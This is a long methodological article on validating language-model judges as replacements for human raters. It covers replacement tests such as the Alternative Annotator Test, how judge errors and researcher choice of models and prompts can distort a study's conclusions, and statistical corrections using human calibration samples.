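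Judges of different types can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had three language models judge 84 items on which a specialized judging model had made confident errors. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. This doesn't prove that all four models were wrong, because the reference labels may sometimes depart from the written criterion. When judges agree with each other but not with the label, a researcher should reread both the criterion and the label.

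Counting votes differently can help if the direction of the shared error is known. In AICET's study, majority voting reduced the largest error in estimating a model's quality only from 17.6% to 14.8%, because most of the judges were too lenient. Rejecting feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected it reduced the error to 2.8%. With judges as strict as the one in *Beyond Case Law*, the same rule would increase the error.

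The method that Amazon Science describes learns from the pattern of votes instead, without human labels. It estimates how reliable each judge is and which judges tend to agree more than their reliability would predict, then gives redundant votes less weight. With ten judges, it was right more often than two simpler methods:

| Task | Simple majority | Votes weighted by reliability | Dependence included |
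|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

Disagreement between judges can also be informative. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, a conference poster by Balasubramanian, gives the example of two judges that tend to agree when the true answer is no and disagree when it is yes. If they disagree on 10% of harmless posts and 70% of toxic ones, a split vote is seven times as likely on a toxic post as on a harmless one, so it is evidence of toxicity that a simple count of votes would miss.

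No analysis of votes alone can detect an error that all the judges make, because unanimous votes look the same whether they are right or wrong. The comparison of 60 judge designs could have missed such errors, because the researchers took the majority verdict as correct for the 553 of 600 items on which at least 90% of the designs agreed. The judges had the right answers in their prompts, so shared mistakes may have been rare, but any that occurred were counted as correct, and any design that got those items right was marked wrong.

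## Deciding whether a judge may replace a human rater

A researcher with 10,000 texts might have people rate 100 of them and want a judge to rate the rest. Agreement statistics alone can't settle whether that is acceptable, because no kappa or correlation is high enough for every purpose. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule. The test leaves out each human rater in turn and compares both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters. If the judge does about as well as at least half of the raters, it passes, and the researcher may use it instead of recruiting more people.

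### How the test works

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each rate the clarity of 100 explanations from 1 to 5, and a judge rates them too. We start by leaving out Ana. For each explanation, we calculate how far the judge's rating and Ana's rating each are from Ben's and Carla's (the square root of the average squared difference). If Ben, Carla and the judge give a 4 and Ana gives a 3, the judge is closer. If they assign labels instead of scores, we calculate the share of the remaining raters who agree with the judge and the share who agree with Ana.

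We then count the explanations on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and those on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. Suppose these counts are 80 and 78 out of 100. Every explanation is in at least one count and ties are in both, so there are 80 + 78 − 100 = 58 ties. The judge is closer on 22 explanations and Ana on 20.

A t-test shows whether this is good enough. For each explanation, d is 1 if Ana is closer, −1 if the judge is closer and 0 for a tie, and

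t = (mean of d − ε) / (s/√n)

Here s is the standard deviation of d, n is the number of items, and ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The null hypothesis is that Ana's advantage is at least ε. The mean of d is 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.02, and s is 0.651. With ε = 0.10, t = −0.12/0.0651 = −1.84 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.034. With ε = 0.15, t = −2.61 and the p-value is about 0.005.

We repeat this for Ben and Carla. Three tests give three chances of a false win, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. It works even when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because each comparison uses the other raters' scores. The limit is 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the middle one and 0.027 for the largest. We find the largest p-value within its limit, then count that test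 and any with smaller p-values as wins.

If all three raters show the same pattern as Ana, the results are:

| | Allowance of 0.10 | Allowance of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| p-value for each rater | 0.034 | 0.005 |
| Limit for the largest p-value | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Raters the judge beats | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Result | Fail | Pass |

The winning rate is the share of raters that the judge beats, and a judge passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold when mistakes have serious consequences.

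"Beats" overstates this result, because a win means only that the judge is probably not worse than the human rater by more than the allowance. Without the allowance, the p-value for Ana would be 0.38, so there is no real evidence that the judge is closer to the panel than she is.

### Choosing the allowance

As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled (such as trained students) and 0.1 when they are crowd-workers. If the raters agree poorly, the allowance should be smaller. Researchers may choose another value if they can justify it, for example by the cost of human ratings or the harm a wrong rating would do.

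So our judge fails if the researcher describes Ana, Ben and Carla as crowd-workers, but passes if the researcher describes them as skilled. An allowance of 0.11 would be enough for it to pass. In experiments with four models, almost all passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and almost all failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose the allowance before they see the ratings.

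The allowance is largest for experts because they are expensive and reliable, but it also allows judges to pass that are noticeably worse than the experts. Suppose each of three experts is closer to the rest of the panel on 24 of 100 items and the judge is closer on 18. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge passes, with a p-value of about 0.017 against each expert.

### Six models from 2024 on ten datasets

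Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets, with tasks ranging from the sentiment of restaurant reviews to the features of skin lesions in photographs. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1, a small Mistral model and two versions of Gemini 1.5. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight datasets. On a ninth, SummEval, two passed once the prompt included four rated examples. None passed on the tenth, MT-Bench. All six models date from 2024, so these results don't show what current models can do.

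A judge can pass on a whole dataset and still fail on parts of it. On the skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on questions about colour, but these models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A researcher who needs ratings of several constructs should test the judge on each construct separately.

SummEval also exposed a weakness in the test. The Mistral model passed as a judge of whether summaries were consistent with their articles, even though its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. People had given a 5 for consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral was the only model that gave 5s about as often.

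A judge that gave every summary a 5 without reading it could pass. If each expert gives a 5 to 89 of 100 summaries, this judge ties with the expert on those 89, so the expert can be closer on at most 11. Even if the expert is closer on all 11, the difference of 0.11 is within the allowance of 0.2, and the p-value is about 0.003. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, and researchers with lopsided ratings should use it.

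### When raters share too few items

The test works best when a few people have all rated the same items. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, though an allowance of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150 items. Many studies can't provide this. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated only ten pairs of texts. After correction for 288 tests, a win requires a p-value below 0.008 at best, which is very hard to reach with ten pairs. The researchers therefore considered the winning rate uninformative and instead reported the average advantage probability, which is the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater left out, averaged over all raters. In our example it is 0.80, only slightly above Ana's own figure of 0.78. Both figures are high because ties count for both the judge and the rater.

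A small panel causes a different problem, because one reviewer can determine whether a judge passes. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, had five reviewers, so the winning rate could change only in steps of 0.2. Two of six judges passed. On the 28 solutions that every judge scored, GPT-5.4 mini had a winning rate of 0.8 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.6. If Opus had beaten one fewer reviewer, it would have failed. The researchers call the result promising rather than established.

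Some fields have hardly any human ratings. Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, describe the shortage of experts who can assess programs in old languages such as COBOL. If each expert rates different programs, we cannot leave one expert out and compare their ratings with the others', because no two experts have rated the same program.

All three designers of the original test helped to develop a version for people who rate different items, provided that each item has at least three ratings. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, draw a random sample of items, take three human ratings for each, and replace one of the three with the judge's. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement and repeat the whole procedure 300 times. The allowance is a tenth of the human disagreement:

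allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

If alpha among human raters is 0.60, the judge may lower it by at most 0.04. The judge passes if the drop stays within the allowance in at least 95% of the repetitions.

In simulations with known right answers and 200 items, judges that were more accurate than the raters passed 98% of the time, and less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate judges passed 88% of the time. Omar and colleagues used these simulations to choose the one-tenth allowance, so real data provide a more independent check. In one collection of photographs with established labels, people's answers match the labels 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed, and all 36 less accurate combinations failed.

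Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when the prompt told them to reason step by step. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one type of prompt. The dataset mattered more than the model:

| Dataset | Alpha among people | Allowed loss | Alpha with one rating from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Models that passed |
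|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.028 | 0.79 | All |
| Flickr8k (images) | 0.87 | 0.013 | 0.82 | None |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.069 | 0.06 | None |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.57 | None |

The number of passes rose from 71 to 95 when each model could use its best prompt. Some of this increase may be due to chance. If an unsuitable judge had an independent 5% chance of passing with each of five prompts, it would have a 23% chance of passing with at least one. The results for different prompts are related, so the true figure is probably lower. A researcher who tries several prompts should still test the chosen one on new items.

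Passing the test means very little when the human raters hardly agree. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha among the raters fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which excludes several of their own datasets.

### Comparing the judge with the spread among people

*Judge's Verdict* uses a simpler method. Its 54 judges and three experts compared 1,994 answers with correct reference answers. For the judges that met its correlation threshold, the researchers then calculated

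z = (judge's average kappa with the experts − mean kappa among the experts) / standard deviation of the experts' kappas

A judge counts as "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is higher. Of the judges tested, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent. A judge that gave every answer the same score would fail, because its kappa would be 0. However, three experts form only three pairs, which is very little data for estimating a standard deviation, and the method doesn't account for the uncertainty in z.

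The published z-scores also don't follow the formula. GPT-4.1 has a kappa of 0.792, below the human mean of 0.801, so its z-score should be negative, but the paper gives +0.41. The scores change sign at a kappa of about 0.78. By a rough calculation, only about half of the 27 judges would qualify if z were measured from 0.801 with a similar spread.

Omar and colleagues leave open whether a super-consistent judge is more reliable than people or oversimplifies. The answer depends partly on what the ratings are for. If the judge is used to measure texts, it may be more useful when it is closer to the panel's consensus than any single member is. If the model stands in for human participants, the same consistency is a fault because it hides how much people differ. For such cases, they offer a stricter version of their test, which a judge fails if it raises agreement by more than the allowance.

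### What a pass permits

A judge that passes one of these replacement tests resembles this particular panel about as closely as another member would, within the test's allowance. This result is more informative than a correlation, but it justifies less than the word "replace" implies.

Passing the test doesn't show that the panel is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge on their test always gives the panel's majority label or, for scores, its mean, so it would repeat any mistake that most of the raters share. Narayanan's comparison of experts and crowd-workers suggests that a different panel could also reverse the result. Researchers could choose weak raters to help a judge pass, so Calderon and colleagues want every study to describe its raters and report how well they agreed.

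A pass also doesn't show that one judge can replace a panel. The tests compare the judge with one rater at a time, but studies often average several people's ratings, which is more reliable. A judge that passes might be better than a single expert, but if it is only as good as one, its ratings would be less reliable than those of a panel of three.

A judge can also resemble the panel overall and still be poor at the task the researcher needs it for. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find flawed items in BLiMP, a collection of paired English sentences for testing knowledge of grammar. The models agreed with the majority of a separate group of people on 94% to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the flawed pairs, while a single person found 47%, though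 with many false alarms. Flawed pairs were so rare that a model that reported none would also have agreed with the majority on about 95% of the pairs.

Finally, the tests count how often a judge is further from the panel than a rater is, but don't take into account which items these are. Ana was closer than the judge on 20 explanations, and the p-value would be the same whether those 20 were scattered at random or all contained everyday examples. If they all contained examples, and the study were testing whether examples make explanations clearer, the judge's errors could create or hide that effect.

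Testing each group separately can reveal some of these problems. Omar and colleagues did this for groups of raters, using chatbot conversations that people of different ages, sexes, races and levels of education had rated for safety. Four models passed when all the raters were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed with Latinx raters, although a judge can also fail because the ratings are too noisy to show that it is good enough.

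A researcher could likewise run the test separately on explanations with and without examples. Passing both tests would not rule out a bias, because the allowance applies to each group. With an allowance of 0.15 and enough items, a judge could be 10 percentage points worse than the raters on one group and 10 points better on the other, and still pass both tests.

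## How rating errors change a study's conclusions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether supporters of party B write more hostile posts than supporters of party A. The researcher has 2,000 posts from each group, and 30% are hostile in both, so the true answer is no. A language model judge finds 90% of the hostile posts in both groups. But party B's supporters swear more when they joke, and the judge mistakes some of this for hostility, so its specificity is 0.95 for party A's posts and 0.85 for party B's.

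| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | 600 | 600 |
| Hostile posts that the judge finds | 540 | 540 |
| False alarms | 70 | 210 |
| Rate of hostility that the judge reports | 30.5% | 37.5% |

The judge is right about 90% of the 4,000 posts, and its kappa with the correct labels is 0.77. Yet it reports 7 percentage points more hostility in group B. The standard error of this difference is

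√(0.305 × 0.695/2,000 + 0.375 × 0.625/2,000) = 0.015

so the difference is about 4.7 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 3 in a million. With 20,000 posts in each group, it would be almost 15 standard errors from zero.

If both groups have the same true rate p, the false difference is

(sensitivity in B − sensitivity in A) × p + (specificity in A − specificity in B) × (1 − p)

which here is 0 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. Equal accuracy in the two groups doesn't prevent the problem. If all the judge's errors in group A were missed hostile posts and all its errors in group B were false alarms, it could be 90% accurate in each group and still report rates of 20% and 40%. For two groups of equal size, the false difference can be as large as twice the judge's overall error rate. It can be larger still for a small group. If group B made up only a tenth of the posts, a judge with 95% accuracy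 overall could be wrong about half of them.

Errors that are equally common in both groups don't create a difference on average, but they shrink a real one by multiplying it by Youden's J. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, true rates of 30% and 33% are measured as 34.0% and 36.4% on average. With 2,000 posts per group, the true difference is 2.0 standard errors from zero and just significant, while the measured difference is 1.6 and not significant. A researcher can therefore argue that a judge's errors make a study underestimate the difference, but only after checking that the errors are equally common in both groups.

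### Wrong conclusions in 37 tasks

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's errors change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts, with five to seven prompts for each task. This produced 13 million labels, which they used to test 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis compared two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran the same regression with human labels and with each model's labels. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if only one of the two results was significant, or if both were significant but in opposite directions.

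| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The false positive rate covers hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns cover the rest. The overall risk is half the sum of the three, so it gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight. GPT-4o produced false positives three times as often as random labels did. That suggests many of its errors differed systematically between the groups, as in the example of the hostile posts.

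The share of significant results that are wrong depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. If half are true, GPT-4o's rates imply that about 32% of its significant results are wrong. If only one in ten is true, about 79% are wrong. Even when GPT-4o correctly found an effect, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average.

The risk ranged from about 5% for the better models judging humour to over 65% for some models judging political ideology. More accurate models tended to have lower risk, but high accuracy did not guarantee low risk. In one task, models read essays that eleven-year-olds wrote in 1969 about their future lives and judged whether each essay mentioned being a housewife. Some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 on this task but a risk of 50%.

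Baumann and colleagues also analysed which features predicted a wrong conclusion. Two-thirds of the variation they could explain came from whether there was a significant difference and how close the p-value was to 0.05. The task accounted for another 21% and the model's F1 score for 8%. The presence of examples in the prompt accounted for 0.1%, and the prompt's level of detail for 0.01%.

Wording can still matter despite these last figures, because they describe average risk. Rewording a prompt can change which conclusions are wrong without changing how many are. The analysis also held accuracy constant, so it left out any benefit from a prompt that makes the labels more accurate. All the features together explained only 15% of the variation, which leaves most wrong conclusions unpredictable.

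### Choosing a judge to get a result

Researchers have long been able to try different analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05, a practice called p-hacking. A language model lets them do something similar earlier, by trying different models and prompts until the labels support their theory. Baumann and colleagues counted how often at least one of their combinations would have produced a chosen wrong result:

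| Wrong result | All 18 models | Seven best models |
|---|---|---|
| A significant difference where human labels show none | 94% | 70% |
| No significant difference where human labels show one | 98% | 68% |
| A significant difference in the opposite direction | 68% | 20% |

These figures are less surprising given how many attempts a researcher can make. Seven models with five prompts each allow 35 attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 83%. The attempts aren't independent, since they use the same texts, but a dishonest researcher needs only one false positive. A reader who sees only that result can't tell that there were 34 other attempts.

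An honest researcher can make the same mistake. Someone who gets no effect might conclude that the prompt was unclear and reword it, but would have left it alone if the first result had been significant. Researchers could also recruit new human raters until they got the result they wanted, but this would take far more time and money.

### How far to trust the 31%

The study treats the results from human labels as the truth. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and a model's labels give 0.04, the model's result counts as a false positive, even though the two estimates may be almost identical. This partly explains why the error rate approached 70% for p-values near 0.05.

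Baumann and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's estimates differed significantly from the human ones. They did in 61% of the cases where GPT-4o's ratings led to a wrong conclusion. Wrong conclusions made up 31% of all cases, so roughly 19% of all cases were clear contradictions. The estimates also differed significantly in 28% of the cases where both sets of ratings led to the same conclusion, and comparing conclusions alone would miss these errors.

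Another weakness is that just over half of the hypotheses split the texts by keywords, by length or at random, and few researchers would study some of these comparisons. The rest used information that came with the texts, such as an author's party or sex.

The study also reports no link between how well human raters agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions about it. But in many of the datasets, the researchers had removed texts on which raters disagreed. Only five tasks had a measured Krippendorff's alpha below 1, which is too little variation to show much about the effect of human agreement. On those five tasks, the researchers tried Calderon and colleagues' test of whether a model can replace a human rater. Judges that did better on the test usually led to fewer wrong conclusions, but a judge that passed could still lead to a wrong one.

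Treating human labels as truth matters most for the proposed remedies. When the researchers combined a sample of human labels with uncorrected model labels, the false positive rate stayed at 30% to 38%. Statistical corrections brought it close to the intended 5%, but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower than any method that used a model. However, the researchers drew these human labels from the same set that defined the right answers, so the labels contained no errors by definition. New human raters would make some mistakes, so their advantage would be smaller.

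### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other 17 models are also old or small by current standards. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on 3,000 tweets. They used 12 task designs that researchers could reasonably choose, such as asking about hate speech before or after offensive language, or showing six tweets at once. The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. For the same tweets, GPT-5.4's estimates averaged 18.6% and GPT-4o mini's averaged 39.8%.

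Repeating a run with the same design gave a median kappa of 0.91, while changing the design lowered it to 0.76. No design choice had a consistent effect that researchers could subtract. For example, showing six tweets at once raised the reported share of hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Human ratings of these tweets also varied with the design of the task, but only about half as much.

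These results are about how common hate speech is, not about differences between groups. If a design raises the rate equally in two groups, the difference between them stays the same. The risk of a wrong conclusion is greater when a researcher compares new ratings with published ones from another model or design, much as the school did when it switched models between two year groups.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, chose questions with known answers so that they didn't have to rely on human labels. In one task, models classified scientific peer reviews as written by people or by AI. All 100 reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so "AI" was presumably always wrong. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on models from GPT-5 Chat to Claude Opus 4.8, and counted a false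 finding whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time, but labelled 11% to 13% as AI-written when given ten at once. None of the five newest models reached 3% under any combination. This is encouraging, but the test was lenient because a model that always answered "human" would also have passed.

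In the other task, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, and the researchers counted a false finding if a model chose it at least 53% of the time. Four of the six newest models reached that threshold under at least one combination. But with only 100 pairs of days, a fair coin would reach 53% in about 31% of attempts, so many of these findings may be luck. A researcher could still p-hack by trying 11 combinations and reporting one that gave a false finding, whether luck or bias produced it.

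### Similar accuracy, different conclusions

Choosing a model with a high benchmark score may not avoid these problems. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, argue that models with similar scores aren't interchangeable, because they are wrong about different items. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 multiple-choice questions, models with more than 60% accuracy disagreed on between 16% and 38% of the questions. Two models that are each right 70% of the time would disagree on at least 42% of questions if their errors were independent, so the models probably share many errors, as Kohli found with other tasks. But they still differ on enough questions to affect research.

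Yang and Wang used a simulation to show how rating errors change a study's conclusions. In their simulation, a new drug multiplied the odds of a side effect by 2.7. Three imaginary judges read the medical notes of 10,000 patients and recorded whether each patient's notes mentioned the side effect.

| Judge's errors | Accuracy | Estimated multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 15% of labels at random | 85% | 1.9 |
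| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug and 1% without it | 94% | 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug and 30% without it | 94% | 4.2 |

The least accurate judge gave the closest estimate of the drug's actual safety. The other two judges had about the same accuracy as each other, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

They then replaced the human ratings in two published studies with ratings from eight models. The first study was a randomized trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils. Human scores of the pupils' writing on social studies gave an effect of 0.44. The models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35, all significantly above zero. Gemma 3 27B gave the estimate closest to 0.44, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with the human ones. The model with the highest correlation, 0.73, gave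 an estimate further from 0.44.

Random noise can explain part of this shrinkage. If the effects are in standard deviations and Gemma's errors were unrelated to the programme, its estimate should have been about 0.65 × 0.44 = 0.29. The actual estimate was 0.35, perhaps because Gemma's errors slightly favoured pupils who had taken part, or perhaps by chance.

The second study examined economic news on Russian state television. According to human raters' labels, the coverage linked Russian officials to good news 24 percentage points more often than to bad news. Labels from some models reproduced this result, but those from two others showed the opposite. One of those two, Gemma 3 27B, disagreed with gpt-oss-120B on half of the news items, as often as if both had answered yes or no at random. The models may have applied different meanings of "attributed to Russian officials", in which case a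 clearer definition might help more than a better model.

The two re-analyses don't fully support the paper's argument about equal accuracy, because Yang and Wang didn't establish that the eight models were equally good at these tasks. All eight were publicly downloadable, and some were small. The re-analyses do show that choosing a model without checking it on the task can determine a study's conclusion.

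### Fixing the judge before seeing the results

To prevent p-hacking, researchers can pre-register their plans, as Sunkavalli did. With a language model, the plan should specify the exact model, prompt and settings, and how the program will handle refusals and unreadable answers. Researchers can still improve the prompt first, but should test it on separate texts and choose the version that best matches the reference labels, not the one that best supports the theory.

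A researcher can secretly run an existing model on the data before registering the plan, so Thomas and colleagues propose naming a set of eligible future models and using the first one to appear after registration. When they followed this procedure themselves, seven combinations produced a false finding with the last model before registration, and only one did with the next model. Across all the models in the food diary task, 73% of the false findings disappeared with the next model. Only about a quarter of all combinations produced a false finding, so a prompt that produced one with one model was barely more likely than any other prompt to produce one with the next.

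The typical wait for a new model was about ten days. But the next model may be worse at the task, so the plan has to set minimum standards for it. A researcher could also register many plans and publish only the one that worked.

Pre-registration wouldn't have prevented the false result about hostile posts, because that researcher tried only one judge with one prompt and reported the outcome honestly. Fixing the judge and prompt in advance stops researchers from choosing a combination whose errors give the result they want, but it doesn't remove the errors the judge makes.

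### Reporting every judge and checking each group

Researchers should report the result from every model and prompt they tried, including the ones they rejected, so that readers can see whether the chosen result is typical. In the Russian television study, reporting only the result from gpt-oss-120B would have hidden the opposite result given by other models. Agreement between two prompts offers little reassurance. Baumann and colleagues could get a false positive for 70% of hypotheses with the seven best models, and this fell only to 59% when they required at least two prompts for the same model to give the same false positive.

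Even if every judge agrees, they may all mistake friendly swearing for hostility. To detect this, researchers need reference labels from each group they compare, and they should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each. Marks and colleagues could do this by splitting their human-labelled Facebook posts by party and week. The human raters could also be harsher on one group, so it helps to hide group membership from them where possible.

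This check needs more labels than researchers may expect. In the example of the hostile posts, people would have to label about 200 randomly chosen posts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between specificities of 0.95 and 0.85. A smaller difference can also mislead a study. If the specificities were 0.95 and 0.90, the judge's labels would show a false difference of 3.5 percentage points between the groups, about 2.4 standard errors from zero. An 80% chance of detecting that difference in specificity would require about 600 labels per group. A check with 50 labels per group that finds no significant difference in errors therefore does not show that the judge's error rates are the same for both groups.

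## Correcting results with a sample of human labels

Researchers can use human labels from each group to correct a judge's results as well as to find its errors. To make the correction, they need a calibration sample, a set of items that both people and the judge have labelled.

### Correcting a rate

As with the chatbots that break a safety rule, the share p of posts that the judge calls hostile depends on the true share θ and on the judge's errors:

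p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the judge would raise if no post were hostile. The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by it reverses the shrinkage that the judge's errors cause. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

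In the hostile-posts example, the true rate was 30% in both groups, but the judge's labels gave 30.5% for group A and 37.5% for group B. The judge's sensitivity was 0.90 in both groups, and its specificity was 0.95 in group A and 0.85 in group B. The corrected rates are (0.305 − 0.05)/0.85 = 30% for group A and (0.375 − 0.15)/0.75 = 30% for group B, so the false difference disappears.

The method extends to scales with more than two answers, but the researcher must then estimate how often the judge gives each score for each true score. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that scored 1,000 papers on a six-point scale and overused the middle scores. The judge gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced this to about 265. Each score needs enough human labels, which are hard to get for rare scores.

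### How precise the corrected rate is

Those results of exactly 30% assume that the researcher knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In practice a calibration sample only provides estimates, and their uncertainty belongs in the confidence interval. The standard error that Lee and colleagues use has three parts:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J

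Here n is the number of posts that only the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of truly harmless and truly hostile posts in the calibration sample. Labelling more posts with the judge reduces only the first part.

Suppose people label another 200 posts from each group and find 60 hostile posts in each sample. The standard error of the corrected rate is then 2.4 percentage points for group A and 3.5 for group B. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −8 to +8 points. The interval from the raw labels was much narrower, from about 4 to 10 points, but excluded the true difference of zero. The 200 human labels alone would give each group a standard error of 3.2 points, so the researcher would get a more precise estimate for group B by using only those labels.

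The formula can understate uncertainty when the calibration sample is small. If a judge gets all 20 hostile posts right, its estimated sensitivity is 1 and the third part of the formula is zero, as if the sensitivity were known exactly. Lee and colleagues therefore add one right and one wrong verdict to each count, which changes 20/20 to 21/22. They also adjust the centre of the interval slightly.

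Lee and colleagues tested these intervals in simulations with 1,000 judge labels and 200 calibration labels. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw labels almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. They also estimated how often each of six chatbots won comparisons on Chatbot Arena, using human votes for a tenth of the comparisons as the calibration sample. The intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, too wide to distinguish chatbots of similar quality.

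A judge must be accurate before this correction beats using the human labels alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85. If both are 0.90, the true rate must also lie between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena qualified, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1 mini qualified.

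### When two groups share a calibration sample

Pooling both groups in one calibration sample is cheaper than labelling a separate sample for each, but it can enlarge a false difference between them. With equal numbers from both groups, the pooled specificity in our example is 0.90. The corrected rates are (0.305 − 0.10)/0.80 = 25.6% for group A and (0.375 − 0.10)/0.80 = 34.4% for group B, so the correction increases the false difference from 7 to almost 9 percentage points.

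A shared correction does nothing to the difference except reverse the usual shrinkage:

corrected difference = raw difference / J

For any judge better than guessing, J is between 0 and 1, so a shared correction cannot shrink a difference or reverse its direction. It also hardly changes the statistical significance, because the standard error grows by almost the same factor. With a pooled sample of 400 posts, the corrected difference is about 4.6 standard errors from zero, compared with 4.7 for the raw difference.

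*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested shared calibration on questions from MMLU-Pro. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge, Mistral Large, then read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key provided the reference labels, so Fiedler knew the true accuracy of both models. Under shared calibration, the judge's error rates came from Qwen's answers only. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

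| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8) | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rate correction, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rate correction, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. Separate calibration avoided this false certainty, but its interval was too wide to be useful. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave similar results.

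Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model and reporting the difference, ΔJ, with a confidence interval. In biology, the judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.46 to −0.13, which is clear evidence against using one correction for both models. In mathematics, the interval included zero (−0.25 to +0.02), but the shared correction still gave a significant difference between two almost equally accurate models. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for shared calibration.

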